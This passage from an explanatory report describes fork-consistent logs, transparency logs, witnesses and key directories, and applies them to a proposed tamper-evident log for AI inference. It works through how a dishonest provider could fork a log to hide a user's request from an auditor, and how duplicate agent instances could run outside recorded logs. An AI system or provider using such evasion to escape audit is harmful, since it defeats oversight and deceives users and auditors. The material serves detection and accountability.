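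Cleo's conflicting signatures also prove her misconduct, and each honest machine stops communicating with her directly once it receives this evidence. With n machines, k of them faulty, no honest machine will encounter more than (n − k)(2ᵏ − 1) forks. For ten machines, three of them faulty, the limit is 49, though Mahajan and colleagues expect the evidence to spread fast enough to keep the actual number much lower.

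In exchange for this resilience, Depot provides weaker consistency even when every machine is honest. A user may miss a change that someone else has already finished. Depot is also designed for data shared by at most a few hundred clients. Users can work around a server that only withholds updates, but they can't prove it did so, because it signs nothing contradictory.

| Condition | What it guarantees after a fork | Do operations wait? | What it assumes of clients |
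|---|---|---|---|
| Fork-linearizability (SUNDR and the 2007 protocols) | Forked users never see each other's later operations undetected | Yes, a reader may wait for a writer | In the 2007 proofs, all are honest and none crash |
| Weak fork-linearizability (FAUST) | One later operation may slip through, but causal order holds | No | Honest, but may crash; FAUST also needs a channel between them |
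| Fork-linearizability with aborts (Linear and Concur) | Same as fork-linearizability | No, but operations may abort | Honest, but may crash |
| Fork-* consistency | One later operation may slip through, and causal order may fail | Yes, with a single server | Honest, in the single-server analysis |
| Fork-join-causal consistency (Depot) | Honest users can rejoin and see both branches | No | Any number may cheat, but they can't block contact between honest ones for ever |

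### Putting a time limit on a hidden fork

SUNDR's time-stamp box, which updates one file every five seconds, offers a simpler remedy. If Ana and Ben both see the box's update from noon, their histories must have been identical until then. If the server forks their histories a second later, the box's next update can appear in only one of them. The other user stops seeing the box's updates and has reason to suspect a fork within seconds.

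Li and colleagues also consider moving the small program that orders operations to a trusted machine. That would prevent forks, but nobody could work while the machine was unreachable. If the time-stamp box goes down, users can keep working and lose only the time limit. The box must be honest, because a corrupt one could sign updates for both branches. Li and colleagues suggest running several boxes, each with its own file, so that users don't depend on any single box.

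Depot extends the idea to every client. Each one regularly writes the current time to an item of its own, called a beacon. If Ana changes something at time t₀, then by

t₀ + 2T_ann + T_prop + Δ

Ben's client either can see the change or suspects that it has missed something. T_ann is the interval between beacon updates, T_prop is the time allowed for an update to spread, and Δ is the permitted clock error. If T_ann and T_prop are 20 seconds each and Δ is one second, the limit is 61 seconds.

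A client that detects a possible gap can warn its user, try another server or contact the silent client directly. But silence doesn't prove a fork, because the other user may just have closed their laptop. Beacons therefore suit machines that are always on better than customers who come and go. One dependable machine would be more useful for those customers.

### When users collude with the server

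The 2007 protocols, FAUST, and the abortable protocols all lack a proven guarantee against dishonest clients. Their proofs don't cover Cleo's false vector, which rejoined Ana's and Ben's histories in the lock-step protocol. For SUNDR, however, Li and colleagues argue that fork consistency still holds among honest users if one considers only the histories those users signed.

The straw-man system, in which each signature covers the whole history, shows why. After the fork, Ana has signed a history that ends with o₄, and Ben has signed one that ends with o₅. Cleo can add signed operations to both branches, which an honest client would refuse to do. She can read Ana's new f2 on one branch and copy its text into her own file on the other, where Ben would see it under Cleo's name. But she can't pass any of Ana's later signed operations to Ben, because Ana's signatures cover a history without o₅.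 The server and Cleo can together change any file that Cleo is allowed to write, but files that only honest users can write remain fork consistent.

This argument is informal, and Cachin and colleagues note that SUNDR's designers never formally stated what it guarantees when clients are faulty. If the argument holds, a provider could open a thousand sham accounts without weakening the guarantee between Ana and Ben. But the guarantee would protect nobody on an instance whose users were all insiders.

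Sham accounts can still mislead honest users who check for a fork. If Ana and Ben each compare histories with Cleo, a sham user, she can show each of them a history that matches their own. A time-stamp box controlled by the provider could do the same every five seconds. To find the fork, Ana and Ben have to compare histories with each other or rely on someone who won't vouch for both versions.

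## How can users who never meet compare the logs they were shown?

Ana and Ben, two customers of an AI provider who don't know each other, can find a fork by comparing their log heads. The heads reveal nothing about their conversations, so neither has to show those to a stranger. Ana and Ben need a channel that the provider doesn't control, because a provider that carried their messages could replace Ana's head with one from Ben's branch before it reached him.

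Users can pass heads directly to one another, which engineers call gossip, or give them to auditors, who collect heads from many people and check that they are consistent. Independent witnesses can co-sign each head, so that a user knows others have received it too. The provider can also anchor its heads by posting them in a public ledger. All four approaches need a quick way to tell whether two heads, taken when the log had different lengths, belong to the same log. The largest system that provides one is Certificate Transparency, which protects web browsers.

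### Public logs of web certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, signed by a company called a certificate authority, stating that a certain public key belongs to that web address. If an authority makes a mistake, or an intruder takes it over, an impostor can get a valid certificate for the bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the bank can find any it never requested, though it can't prevent them from being issued.

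In the 2021 specification *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling expect browsers eventually to refuse unlogged certificates. Certificate authorities would then have to log every certificate they issue, because an unlogged one would be useless. An AI provider has no similar incentive to log work it does for itself.

When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp that commits the log's operator to adding the certificate. The website passes this timestamp on to browsers. The operator also publishes signed tree heads, another name for log heads. Monitors download every new entry and look for suspicious certificates. Anyone who holds a timestamp can later ask for an inclusion proof, the path of hashes from an entry to the root. If the operator can't supply one, the timestamp is evidence that it broke its commitment.

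Laurie and colleagues concede that an operator can evade these safeguards by showing different clients different versions of the log. Their specification contains no remedy, so they consider it "necessary to treat each log as a trusted third party".

### A log that grows from four entries to seven

Laurie and colleagues give an example with seven entries, whose hashes are a, b, c, d, e, f and j. The log combines them as follows:

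g = H(a, b), h = H(c, d), k = H(g, h)

i = H(e, f), l = H(i, j)

root = H(k, l)

When the log had only its first four entries, its root was k. The inclusion proof for the fifth entry is f, j and k. The user hashes the entry to get e, then computes i, l and the root. (The full formulas put one marker in front of an entry and another in front of a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.)

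Suppose Ana holds the signed head for four entries and obtains Ben's head for seven. She asks the operator for a consistency proof, which here is the single hash l. She computes H(k, l) and compares it with Ben's root. If they match, the left half of Ben's tree has the same hash k that commits the operator to her four entries.

If the operator had changed the third entry in Ben's version, c and h would be different, and k would become some other value k′. Ben's root would then be H(k′, l). To satisfy Ana, the operator would need some hash x for which H(k, x) = H(k′, l), which would mean finding two different inputs with the same hash.

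The proof is so short because four is a power of two, which makes the old root one of the nodes in the new tree. Other lengths take more hashes:

| Entries under Ana's head | Proof | Old root | New root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | c, d, g, l | H(g, c) | H(H(g, H(c, d)), l) |
| 4 | l | k, which Ana already has | H(k, l) |
| 6 | i, j, k | H(k, i) | H(k, H(i, j)) |

A proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For 80 million entries, that is 28 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

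An operator that has forked its log can still give Ana a valid consistency proof between any two heads on her branch, and do the same for Ben on his. It can't give a valid proof between a head from Ana's branch and one from Ben's, so someone has to hold both heads to detect the fork.

### Gossip, auditors and ledgers

FAUST's clients gossip by contacting each other directly when they have heard nothing new for a while. That suits a small team, but a web browser or chatbot app has millions of users, who are strangers and often offline. Gossip can also threaten privacy. If a malicious operator signs a slightly different head for each user, for instance by varying the timestamp, it can tell who passed on a head that turns up elsewhere.

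*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) assigns the auditor's job to other machines in the same network. In one of its examples, a server has ten units of storage to lend. It grants eight units to one client and five to another, and could hide this by keeping two logs, one for each client, that would both look correct.

In PeerReview, every message carries its sender's signed log head, and the recipient acknowledges it with its own. Machines forward the heads they receive to a small group that watches the sender. (PeerReview calls these watchers witnesses, but unlike the co-signing witnesses described below, they read the whole log.) From time to time, each watcher takes the earliest and latest heads it has and asks the sender for all the entries between them. These must form one hash chain that passes through every other head the watcher has collected. The storage server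 can't produce such a chain, because its two clients hold heads from different logs. If a machine doesn't answer, the watchers can only suspect it until it does.

The method fails if a faulty machine has only faulty watchers. In a network of 1,000 machines, a tenth of them faulty, each machine needs 100 watchers to rule that out. Haeberlen and colleagues show that far fewer are enough if one accepts a small probability P that some machine has only faulty watchers. With N machines, of which a fraction φ are faulty, the number of watchers per machine is

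ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ, rounded up.

If P is one in a million, the network of 1,000 machines needs nine watchers for each. PeerReview still detects only faults that affect an honest machine, so colluding machines can exchange messages that no watcher detects.

Anchoring relies on a ledger that many independent computers maintain, such as the Ethereum blockchain. The operator posts each head at an agreed place in the ledger, and users check that the heads they received match the posted ones. A 2016 design by Joseph Bonneau, which is among the CONIKS project's publications, uses Ethereum to audit a directory of encryption keys.

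Everyone has to agree on where in the ledger the heads are posted, or the operator could direct Ana to one series of heads and Ben to another. The ledger may also accept a head that doesn't extend the previous one, so somebody still has to check the consistency proofs. If the operator posts once an hour, a fork can go unnoticed for up to an hour, much as SUNDR's time-stamp box leaves a gap of five seconds.

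### Split views on record

On 28 February 2017 a certificate log run by the security company Venafi forked by accident. Ayer (2017) reported in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* that Venafi had signed one head for 90,161 entries and, about nine minutes later, another for 90,167, with no valid consistency proof between them. The certificate at position 90,160 also differed from the one Ayer had recorded there earlier.

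Venafi explained in the same discussion that an outage at Amazon's storage service had stopped the log's backups while the log went on accepting certificates. Later that day an automatic recovery loaded the last good backup, which was almost five hours old, and the server signed a new head based on it. This had the same effect as a rollback attack. Nine monitors received the new head in the roughly two minutes before Venafi stopped the server.

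Engineers disagreed about whether the log should lose its approved status. Ben Laurie, who co-wrote the specification, argued that it should keep that status if it still contained every certificate it had promised to include. Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team replied that outsiders can't know how many timestamps an operator issues between two heads, so a promised certificate could disappear with the abandoned branch. Venafi said it had issued no timestamps in that period. Ayer pointed out that an operator can't take back a signed head, so any monitor that later came across the bad one would raise the alarm again.

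In the October 2025 talk *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures since 2016, 16 of which were fatal to the log. Four logs, including Venafi's, signed inconsistent heads. In 2016 an operator reused a log's key for a test log, and in 2020 an operator connected a test log to the storage of a live one, which damaged two logs. Six other failures involved timestamps for certificates that never appeared in the log. Ayer recommends that operators issue a timestamp only after signing and storing a head that covers the certificate.

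All four logs became inconsistent by mistake, and mistakes are easier to catch than deliberate forks. Venafi's server sent its bad head to anyone who asked, whereas an operator that wanted to deceive one person would send the false head to that person's browser and the true one to every monitor. The lack of deliberate split views on Ayer's list is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. O'Brien (2020) writes in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome can't distinguish accidental from intentional misbehaviour. Chrome's policy therefore requires timestamps from more than one log, so that a single dishonest operator isn't enough to deceive a browser.

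Monitors are good at finding faults in the version of a log they see. According to *How CT Logs Fail*, in 2021 an independent monitor recomputed the root of a log with more than 65 million entries and found that the result didn't match the published head. The operator traced the error to a single flipped bit in one entry.

Browser makers run the checks that come closest to the user's own view. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a system that tests whether logs are available, include the certificates they should and stay consistent. Chrome also audits timestamps that browsers have received. In March 2025, these audits were regularly reporting violations by two DigiCert logs, and the Chrome team asked that the logs stop accepting certificates (*DigiCert working to address log issues*, 2025). Users whose browsers take part in such audits don't need to meet, but they must trust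 the browser's maker.

### What a witness signs

Witnesses move the comparison to an earlier stage, before a user accepts a head. The designers of Sigsum, a transparency log, call this "a proactive gossip protocol". *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification, sets out the procedure:

1. The log's operator sends the witness a new signed head, the length of the log when the witness last signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
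2. The witness checks the operator's signature and confirms that the old length matches its own record.
3. It verifies the consistency proof. If the log hasn't grown, the old and new roots must be identical.
4. It saves the new head and returns its own signature, with the time.

A witness needs to store only one head per log, but it must check and save each new head as a single step. Suppose heads for 100 and 120 entries arrive together and both pass the checks before either is saved. If the witness saves the longer one first and then overwrites it with the shorter, it loses its record of the last 20 entries. The operator could then get it to sign a head with different entries after the 100th.

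The companion specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, defines the signature to mean that, at the stated time, the signed head was that of the longest consistent version of the log the witness had observed. A witness must state any other claim separately, such as that it has kept a full copy of the log. Its first signature on a log is no evidence of how the log has grown, because the witness has no earlier head for comparison.

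One honest witness can therefore show that the operator only added entries to the log it saw, but not that everyone saw the same log, because the operator may have shown another version to people who never consult this witness. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* recommends that users require signatures from a set number of witnesses in a fixed pool.

The number of witnesses an operator must corrupt to fork the log depends on how much two groups of signers must overlap. Suppose all users require signatures from at least m of the same N witnesses. The operator needs m signatures on each branch, so at least 2m − N witnesses must sign both. An honest witness never signs two incompatible heads, so those witnesses must be corrupt. With 15 witnesses, the operator would have to corrupt five if the threshold is ten, but only one if it is eight. If Ana and Ben use different pools,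 the two groups may not overlap at all, and both users could hold fully signed heads from different branches.

Enough signatures from a shared pool show that the log has only grown and that everyone who checks them sees the same version, though some may see it later than others. They don't show that the entries are true, because witnesses don't read the entries. If a provider records a response its model never gave, or omits one it did give, each new head still extends the last and the witnesses still sign. The signatures also don't rule out an unlogged instance, because running one doesn't affect the heads.

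An operator could also exploit delay by giving users the latest head while showing monitors an older one, so that nobody examines the newest entries. The two heads are compatible, and both carry valid signatures. The witness protocol lists this as an open problem and suggests that monitors may need signatures from more witnesses than users do.

### How far witnessing has got

Witness networks exist but are still small. Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world run 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small machines with open hardware and software. One Google team, TrustFabric, operates the network they all belong to, so they count as a single witness for reputation. Google also runs development and staging witnesses, and was still preparing its production witness when it published its witness list.

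Two smaller companies offer some independence from Google. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing and a staging witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* says to expect bugs and that a failure won't page anyone. Both companies also run certificate logs, and Geomys hosts its witness on the same machine as its production logs.

The web's move to quantum-resistant signatures may make co-signing routine. These signatures are large, and Chrome's *Moving Forward Together* notes that a secure connection often relies on more than five signatures and two public keys. In *Merkle Tree Certificates*, Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) propose a certificate with logging built in. A certificate authority would log every certificate it issues and sign one head for many certificates. An earlier draft, the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), explains that each certificate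 would combine the authority's signature, signatures from other parties who check the log, and an inclusion proof.

This is still at the testing stage. Clements (2026) announced in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that Chrome would take applications for non-production co-signers from July 2026. In 2025, Chrome presented options ranging from signatures by two outside parties with full copies of the log to a signature from Chrome alone. Chrome's signature alone would give the smallest certificates, but users would depend on one company to refuse a forked log.

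### Directories of public keys

Anyone can read the entries in a certificate log, but AI conversations are private. So a closer parallel is key transparency, which checks the directories of public keys behind encrypted messaging. When Ben sends Ana an encrypted message, his app asks the messaging company for her public key. If the company supplies a key of its own instead, it can read the message. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) proposed a remedy at a time when WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage relied on such company-run directories.

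In CONIKS, the company arranges all names and keys in a hash tree and signs the root at regular intervals, such as every hour. Each signed root includes the hash of the previous one, so if the company forks the directory, it must keep the branches apart forever, as in SUNDR. When Ben looks up Ana's key, he gets an inclusion proof. Ana's app checks her own entry in every new version of the directory, so she will see a false key unless the company puts it only on a branch it hides from her.

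Apps look for a hidden branch by asking randomly chosen auditors which root they have seen. In CONIKS, the auditors are mainly other messaging companies. Suppose the company shows Ana's branch to a fraction f of honest auditors and Ben's to the rest, and that Ana and Ben each make k random checks. The probability that both miss the fork is (f(1 − f))ᵏ. The company maximizes this by splitting the auditors evenly, which gives 1/4ᵏ, or about one in a thousand with five checks each and one in a million with ten. Auditors who collude with the company make a miss more likely, because they can confirm whatever root a user already has. The checks also need a network connection that the company can't block.

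Ana can check her entry without learning who else is in the directory. The company uses a secret key to compute each name's position in a way that others can verify but not predict, and the tree contains only a concealed form of users' keys. For a service with about four billion users and hourly updates, Melara and colleagues calculate that an app would download under 20 KB a day to monitor its own entry and about 2.5 KB to audit a company's roots. To protect commercial secrets, the company can also add dummy entries that hide its number of users, but an outsider can then learn only an upper limit on the number of real entries.

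Key transparency is now in use, though its standards are unfinished. *A witness ecosystem* (Meunier, 2024) refers to several deployments and proposes adding a third role, the witness, to the existing two, the monitor who checks one user's entry and the auditor who checks the structure of the log. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) was still a draft in June 2026.

A user who detects a false entry can't always prove that it's false. Two incompatible signed roots are evidence that anyone can verify. But if the company changes Ana's key in the one directory that everybody sees, it can claim that she requested the change after losing her phone. Under the default settings in CONIKS, Ana knows this is false but can't prove it. Under the strict settings, her old key must sign every change, which gives her proof, but she can't update her account if she loses that key. Xing and colleagues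 use joint signatures on chatbot records for the same purpose.

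## What would a fork-consistent inference log look like?

Engineers could combine the techniques described so far into an inference log that exposes forks. In the hypothetical design below, users sign their requests, as in SUNDR. The Merkle tree and proofs work as in Certificate Transparency, and independent witnesses co-sign the tree heads.

Ana's client has a signing key and remembers the last log head it accepted. An auditor keeps a full copy of the log's entries, which contain hashes in place of prompts and responses. When Ana asks a question about her contract, the steps are:

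1. Her client generates a random number, called a salt, and hashes it together with her prompt. It signs this hash along with the last head it accepted, then sends the provider the signed message, the prompt and the salt.
2. The provider runs the model. It makes an entry out of Ana's signed message, a salted hash of the response, the model's version and the time.
3. It puts the entry in the next free place in the log's Merkle tree and signs a new head.
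4. The witnesses check that the new head extends the last one they signed, and co-sign it.
5. The provider sends Ana the response with a signed receipt. This gives her entry's place in the log, an inclusion proof, the co-signed head and a consistency proof from the head she sent.
6. Her client checks the prompt and response against the entry, then verifies the signatures and proofs. It keeps the receipt, and her next request will carry the new head.
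7. The auditor downloads the new entries, recomputes the heads and compares them with any receipts that users send in.

For a log of 80 million entries with ten witness signatures of 64 bytes each, a receipt is about 2.5 KB, most of it hashes for the two proofs. On a busy service, the provider would sign one head for each batch of entries, perhaps once a second. A chatbot could show Ana the response at once and deliver the receipt a moment later. In the meantime, the provider could send a signed promise, as certificate logs do, but it might break that promise.

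The prompt that reaches the model may also differ from the one Ana typed, for instance because a company's gateway added instructions. In *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signed statements about responses from model APIs, each trusted intermediary signs the hash of the request it received together with the hash of the one it passed on. These signed pairs must form a chain from the user's original request to the one the provider processed. Ana's entry could include such a chain.

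Ana's client sends the last head it accepted, even if the log has since grown by thousands of entries. This lets requests overlap, whereas they would have to queue if every user needed the current head.

In return, the guarantee is slightly weaker than SUNDR's. If the provider forks the log, Ben's next request still carries a head from before the fork, so the provider can enter it on both branches. After Ben's client accepts a head from one branch, his later requests fit only that branch. FAUST makes a similar exception for one operation.

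### Hiding a request from the auditor

Suppose the provider wants to hide Ana's contract question from the auditor. It shows Ana a log with the question as the third entry and gives the auditor a log without it. The letters stand for the hashes of the entries.

| Place | Ana's log | The auditor's log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a: Ben's translation | a: Ben's translation |
| 2 | b: Ana's earlier request | b: Ana's earlier request |
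| 3 | c: Ana's contract question | d: Ben's next request |
| 4 | d: Ben's next request | e: another customer's request |

The provider signs a different root for each log:

R = H(H(a, b), H(c, d)) for Ana

R′ = H(H(a, b), H(d, e)) for the auditor

Ana's checks pass because her version of the log contains her entry and R extends the head she had before. The auditor's checks also pass because R′ matches the four entries in its copy.

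The mismatch appears when Ana sends the auditor her receipt. The auditor combines c with the two hashes in her inclusion proof, d and H(a, b), and gets R. The provider's signature on R is valid, but the auditor's own copy of the log gives R′. Both heads cover four entries, so the provider can't blame a delay. Its two signatures are evidence that anyone can verify, and Ana hasn't had to reveal her question.

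Even if Ana never sends the receipt, her next request limits the provider, because it carries R, signed by the provider, inside a message that Ana has signed. If the provider enters this request in the auditor's log, the auditor will find a head that doesn't match the first four entries. The provider therefore has to hide all her later requests from the auditor. It could copy her later prompts into the auditor's log under a sham account, but her receipts still wouldn't match that log.

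A permanent fork can be detected only if someone other than the provider acts. Either Ana's client keeps her receipts and Ana gives one to the auditor, or she and the auditor both require signatures from the same pool of witnesses. An honest witness won't sign both R and R′, so if enough witnesses are honest, either Ana or the auditor will receive a head with too few signatures.

Without witnesses, the provider's risk of exposure grows with the number of customers it deceives. If one customer in a hundred sends in receipts, and the provider can't tell which, hiding one customer's requests carries a 1% risk. Hiding 300 customers' requests raises the risk to about 95%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An auditor can also open an account and collect its own receipts. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for checking how providers run their models, the auditor poses as an ordinary user and reveals itself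 only after it has the responses.

The provider might refuse to issue a receipt. Ana's client would notice at once, but she would have nothing signed to show anyone else.

### Keeping prompts private

The salt stops outsiders from guessing what Ana asked. Without it, anyone with a copy of the log could hash a likely prompt, such as "Is this contract valid?", and look for a match. With a salt of 128 random bits, they would also have to guess the salt, which is infeasible. Ana can later prove what she asked by revealing the prompt and salt for that one entry.

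The provider still sees the prompt, because it has to run the model on it. If an auditor may one day need to read a conversation, somebody must also keep the text. *Agent Flight Recorder* stores it outside the log, in encrypted form, with a separate key for each event. A master key generates a key Kₜ for each batch t, and that key generates one for each event i in the batch:

Kₜ = KDF(master key, t)

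kₜ,ᵢ = KDF(Kₜ, i)

Here KDF is a function that derives one key from another and can't be run backwards. An operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor can't work out the other keys from them. But a court that obtains the batch key can read the whole batch.

Encryption can also protect receipts on a public log. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol for AI agents that call outside services. The service signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the result, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log with witnesses. The agent's operator can't forge the receipt, because the service holds the signing key. Ana's case is less favourable, because the provider both does the work and signs the receipt. The signature is useful to her mainly because the provider can't later deny having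 made it.

Hashing and encryption don't hide patterns of use. A Sello receipt carries a hash of the agent's access token outside the encrypted part so that the owner can find the receipt, but this also lets anyone who reads the log see which receipts share a token. In Ana's log, her public key would reveal how often she uses the service and when. Changing keys would make this harder to see but would also break the link between her earlier and later requests.

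Removing an entry from a Merkle tree changes the root, but the provider can delete the text and leave the hash. In the scheme with batch keys, destroying an event's key isn't enough, because anyone with the batch key can generate it again. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves open whether destroying keys would satisfy the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Once the text is gone, the log still proves that an exchange took place, but only someone with their own copy can show what it contained.

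### A log for one user's devices

Xing and colleagues have built the closest published system, VCT, as a Python prototype. It treats each prompt and its response as one item in a hash chain. Suppose Ana asks two questions and then regenerates the second answer. Her conversation now has two chains with the same beginning:

n₁ = H(0, Q₁, A₁)

n₂ = H(n₁, Q₂, A₂)

n₂′ = H(n₁, Q₂, A₂′)

The full formula also covers the model's settings, any attached files and the time. One Merkle tree combines the ends of the chains, n₂ and n₂′, into a root for the conversation. A second tree combines the roots of all Ana's conversations into a root for her account. Her device and the server both sign this account root.

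In an ordinary log, the regenerated answer would look the same as a fork, because both produce two histories that share a beginning. In VCT, a single account root covers both of Ana's answers, whereas a malicious fork produces two account roots. Ana's phone might hold a root that covers only the first answer, and her laptop a root that covers only the second, each with valid signatures from both sides.

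The two roots can also differ simply because Ana has used one device more recently. Both devices must therefore synchronise with the server before comparing roots, and Ana has to stop chatting until they have finished. If the roots still differ, the server has shown the devices different versions of the log.

Another check stops the server from hiding a message and revealing it later. Suppose the laptop synchronises at noon, and the latest state it receives from the server is from 11:50. If the server later delivers a message that Ana sent from her phone at 11:55, the laptop rejects it, because the server should have included it at noon.

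VCT's published procedure for proving a fork to outsiders could implicate an honest server. It accepts any two different account roots that carry valid signatures from both sides. But an honest server signs a new root after every message, so a dishonest user could present Monday's root and Tuesday's as proof of a fork. The server keeps a record of each change and could use it to show how one state led to the other. For the procedure to be sound, outsiders would have to ask for that record before blaming the server.

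In a test with 20 conversations and about 21 KB of text per exchange, VCT's hashes, signatures and related records took up 20,896 bytes, or 0.9% as much space as the text. When each exchange was a 41-byte placeholder, the same records took up about 299% as much space as the text, so the percentage depends almost entirely on the length of the exchanges. Adding a message of realistic length took about 9 milliseconds, merging changes from several devices took 58 milliseconds, and comparing two devices' roots took 0.3 milliseconds. These times exclude the network and the model itself. Xing and colleagues expect that accounts in use for years may need a way to prune old records.

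VCT avoids a single log for all users because conversations are private. It therefore wouldn't catch a provider that hid Ana's account from an auditor unless Ana came forward.

### Why hash chains missed every fork

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested how much each layer of a log adds. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions and recorded how often the verifier noticed:

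| Attack | Hash chain | With a Merkle tree added | With outside anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not reveal changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. The Merkle tree revealed those changes because the recorder had already committed to every event in the batch.

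Neither could detect a fork, because each branch is a valid log. For the last column, the recorder posted a root for each batch of 100 events to a public blockchain. The verifier found that the forked branch's roots didn't match the posted ones.

Like the 0%, the 100% follows directly from the design, because two different batches can't in practice have the same root and the verifier had the correct anchors from the start. The result supports keeping a copy of the root where the operator can't change it, but this doesn't require a blockchain. Ana's receipt or a witness's record would also work. The researchers didn't test other outside records, such as time-stamping services.

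Anchoring can be cheap. At the fees the researchers assumed, 1,000 postings would cost $6,885 on Ethereum but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The cost depends on the number of postings, not the number of requests, so a provider that posted a root every minute would pay about $3.30 a day on the cheaper network. An operator can delay its postings, so somebody has to watch for gaps.

A group can refuse to accept a fork instead of detecting it afterwards. *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (2026) describes a log that members of a swarm keep jointly. A record takes effect only when enough members have signed its position and hash. A member that signs two different records for one position creates proof of its own misconduct. In 50 trials at each swarm size (10, 50 and 100 members), every honest member detected the attempted fork, and no forked record took effect.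 The witnesses in Ana's log work on the same principle, but sign for a batch of entries at a time.

### Numbering entries to reveal gaps

Anchoring doesn't help if an event never reaches the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) try to make some omissions visible by numbering the entries on each channel.

Their architecture records AI agents whenever they call a model, use a tool, send a message to another agent, write to memory or delegate a task. Each of these five points has a separate recorder, outside the agents' control, that gives every event the next number for its channel and adds it to a hash chain. If event 44 arrives right after event 42, the system can immediately raise an alarm that 43 is missing.

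Ana's client could number her requests in the same way and sign the numbers. The auditor would then notice a missing request without needing her receipt, as long as it saw a later request. If the provider hid her last request, or all of them from some point on, the auditor couldn't tell whether requests were being hidden or Ana had stopped using the service.

The numbers cover only monitored channels. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want the operator, before the system starts, to publish a signed list of the channels it records and the ones it knows it doesn't. They also accept that no single organisation can defeat a dishonest recorder internally, and look for inconsistencies between records kept by different organisations. HANSARD is still a proposal, and its designers haven't established whether it would be practical for a busy service.

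### Two instances with the same identity

No published work appears to apply fork consistency to duplicate instances of a deployed model. VCT applies it to conversation records, and the research that discusses duplicates is mostly about the identity of AI agents.

*AI Identity* (2026) warns that someone could run hundreds of instances of an agent at once under one credential and use them to sway a vote or a reputation system. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out that if someone copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies have the same identifier, and only coordination between the servers can ensure that just one copy has the authority to act. *SAGA* (2025), a security architecture for agents, limits what a copy can do but doesn't reveal that the copy exists. An agent can't register its copy as a new agent, so the copy inherits the original's keys and is restricted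 to the original's powers.

The most similar technical experiment is in Suzuki's *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026). Suzuki generated the weights of a tiny neural network from a private key and recorded each step of its operation on a test version of the Solana blockchain. At every step, the blockchain checked a proof that the weights still matched the key. The agent ran for 2.36 days with two restarts, and the blockchain rejected a substitute with different weights.

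Two copies with the same key would have to compete to add the next step to a single public history. But a copy could still run without recording its steps there. The method also doesn't work for an ordinary AI model, because Suzuki's 416 weights are effectively random numbers computed from the key, whereas a deployed model gets its weights from training.

Fork consistency could expose a duplicate that uses the log. Suppose an instance has its own signing key, and each of its log entries includes the hash of the previous one. If someone copies the running instance and its key after entry 500, and both instances keep logging, each will sign its own entry 501. Anyone who sees both entries has proof that two instances share one identity. If the duplicate writes no entries, the chain doesn't fork, and this method can't detect the duplicate.

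## What changes when the server is a fleet of machines?

Researchers designed fork consistency for one server that keeps one shared history, but providers of popular models run many instances at once, often at several sites and through several companies. Two entries numbered 501 are evidence of a duplicate only if a single instance was supposed to write that chain.

Cachin and colleagues assume that the clients are honest, but the "one server" in their model can be dishonest and can consist of many machines. A dishonest provider with 10,000 machines still counts as a single faulty server in their proofs, so the extra machines give it no new way to rejoin forked histories.

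An honest provider has to make its machines act like one server with one history, or clients will raise false alarms. Letting the machines vote doesn't solve the trust problem, because voting fails when too many of them are faulty. If the provider is dishonest, all of them may be faulty, since it controls every one.

### Duplicates are normal

Kubernetes is widely used open-source software for running programs across many machines. Kubernetes' *Inference Pool* describes a feature for managing a group of model servers that share a base model, server software and chip type. A component called an endpoint picker tracks how busy each server is and sends each request to the best-placed one. Because of this load balancing, Ana's first question may go to one instance and her follow-up to another.

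A provider's instances don't all use the same hardware. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs (InfoQ, 2025). The same article describes three overlapping faults in the service, including a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The faults' symptoms differed between platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause.

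Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tried to learn more about the systems behind a model's name. Over two months, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, from one account and with fixed settings, and collected 69,600 responses. Each response included a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that handled the request. Responses to each name carried between 37 and 223 different codes, even when the name referred to a fixed, dated version of a model. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses to any one name.

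Customers can't use these codes to work out how many instances exist, because each code identifies a configuration rather than an instance. A thousand instances could share one code, and a single instance could go through several as its software changes. The provider also chooses the codes, and OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated.

A second instance is no sign of wrongdoing, so an auditor has to check whether the number and use of instances match what the provider declared. Suppose the provider declares 400 instances for customers, 20 for testing and 5 for internal research. A 426th instance would violate the declaration. So would using one of the 400 customer instances for internal research at night, although the count would still be correct. The correct count also changes whenever the provider starts or stops instances to meet demand.

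### Two instances rarely contradict each other

Answering a request doesn't change a model's weights, and the interface to the model usually has no memory. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that its interface is stateless, so the client resends the whole conversation with each new message. When Ana asks her follow-up question, her client resends the contract and the first summary, and any instance can continue from there. The client can also include earlier "responses" that Claude never gave.

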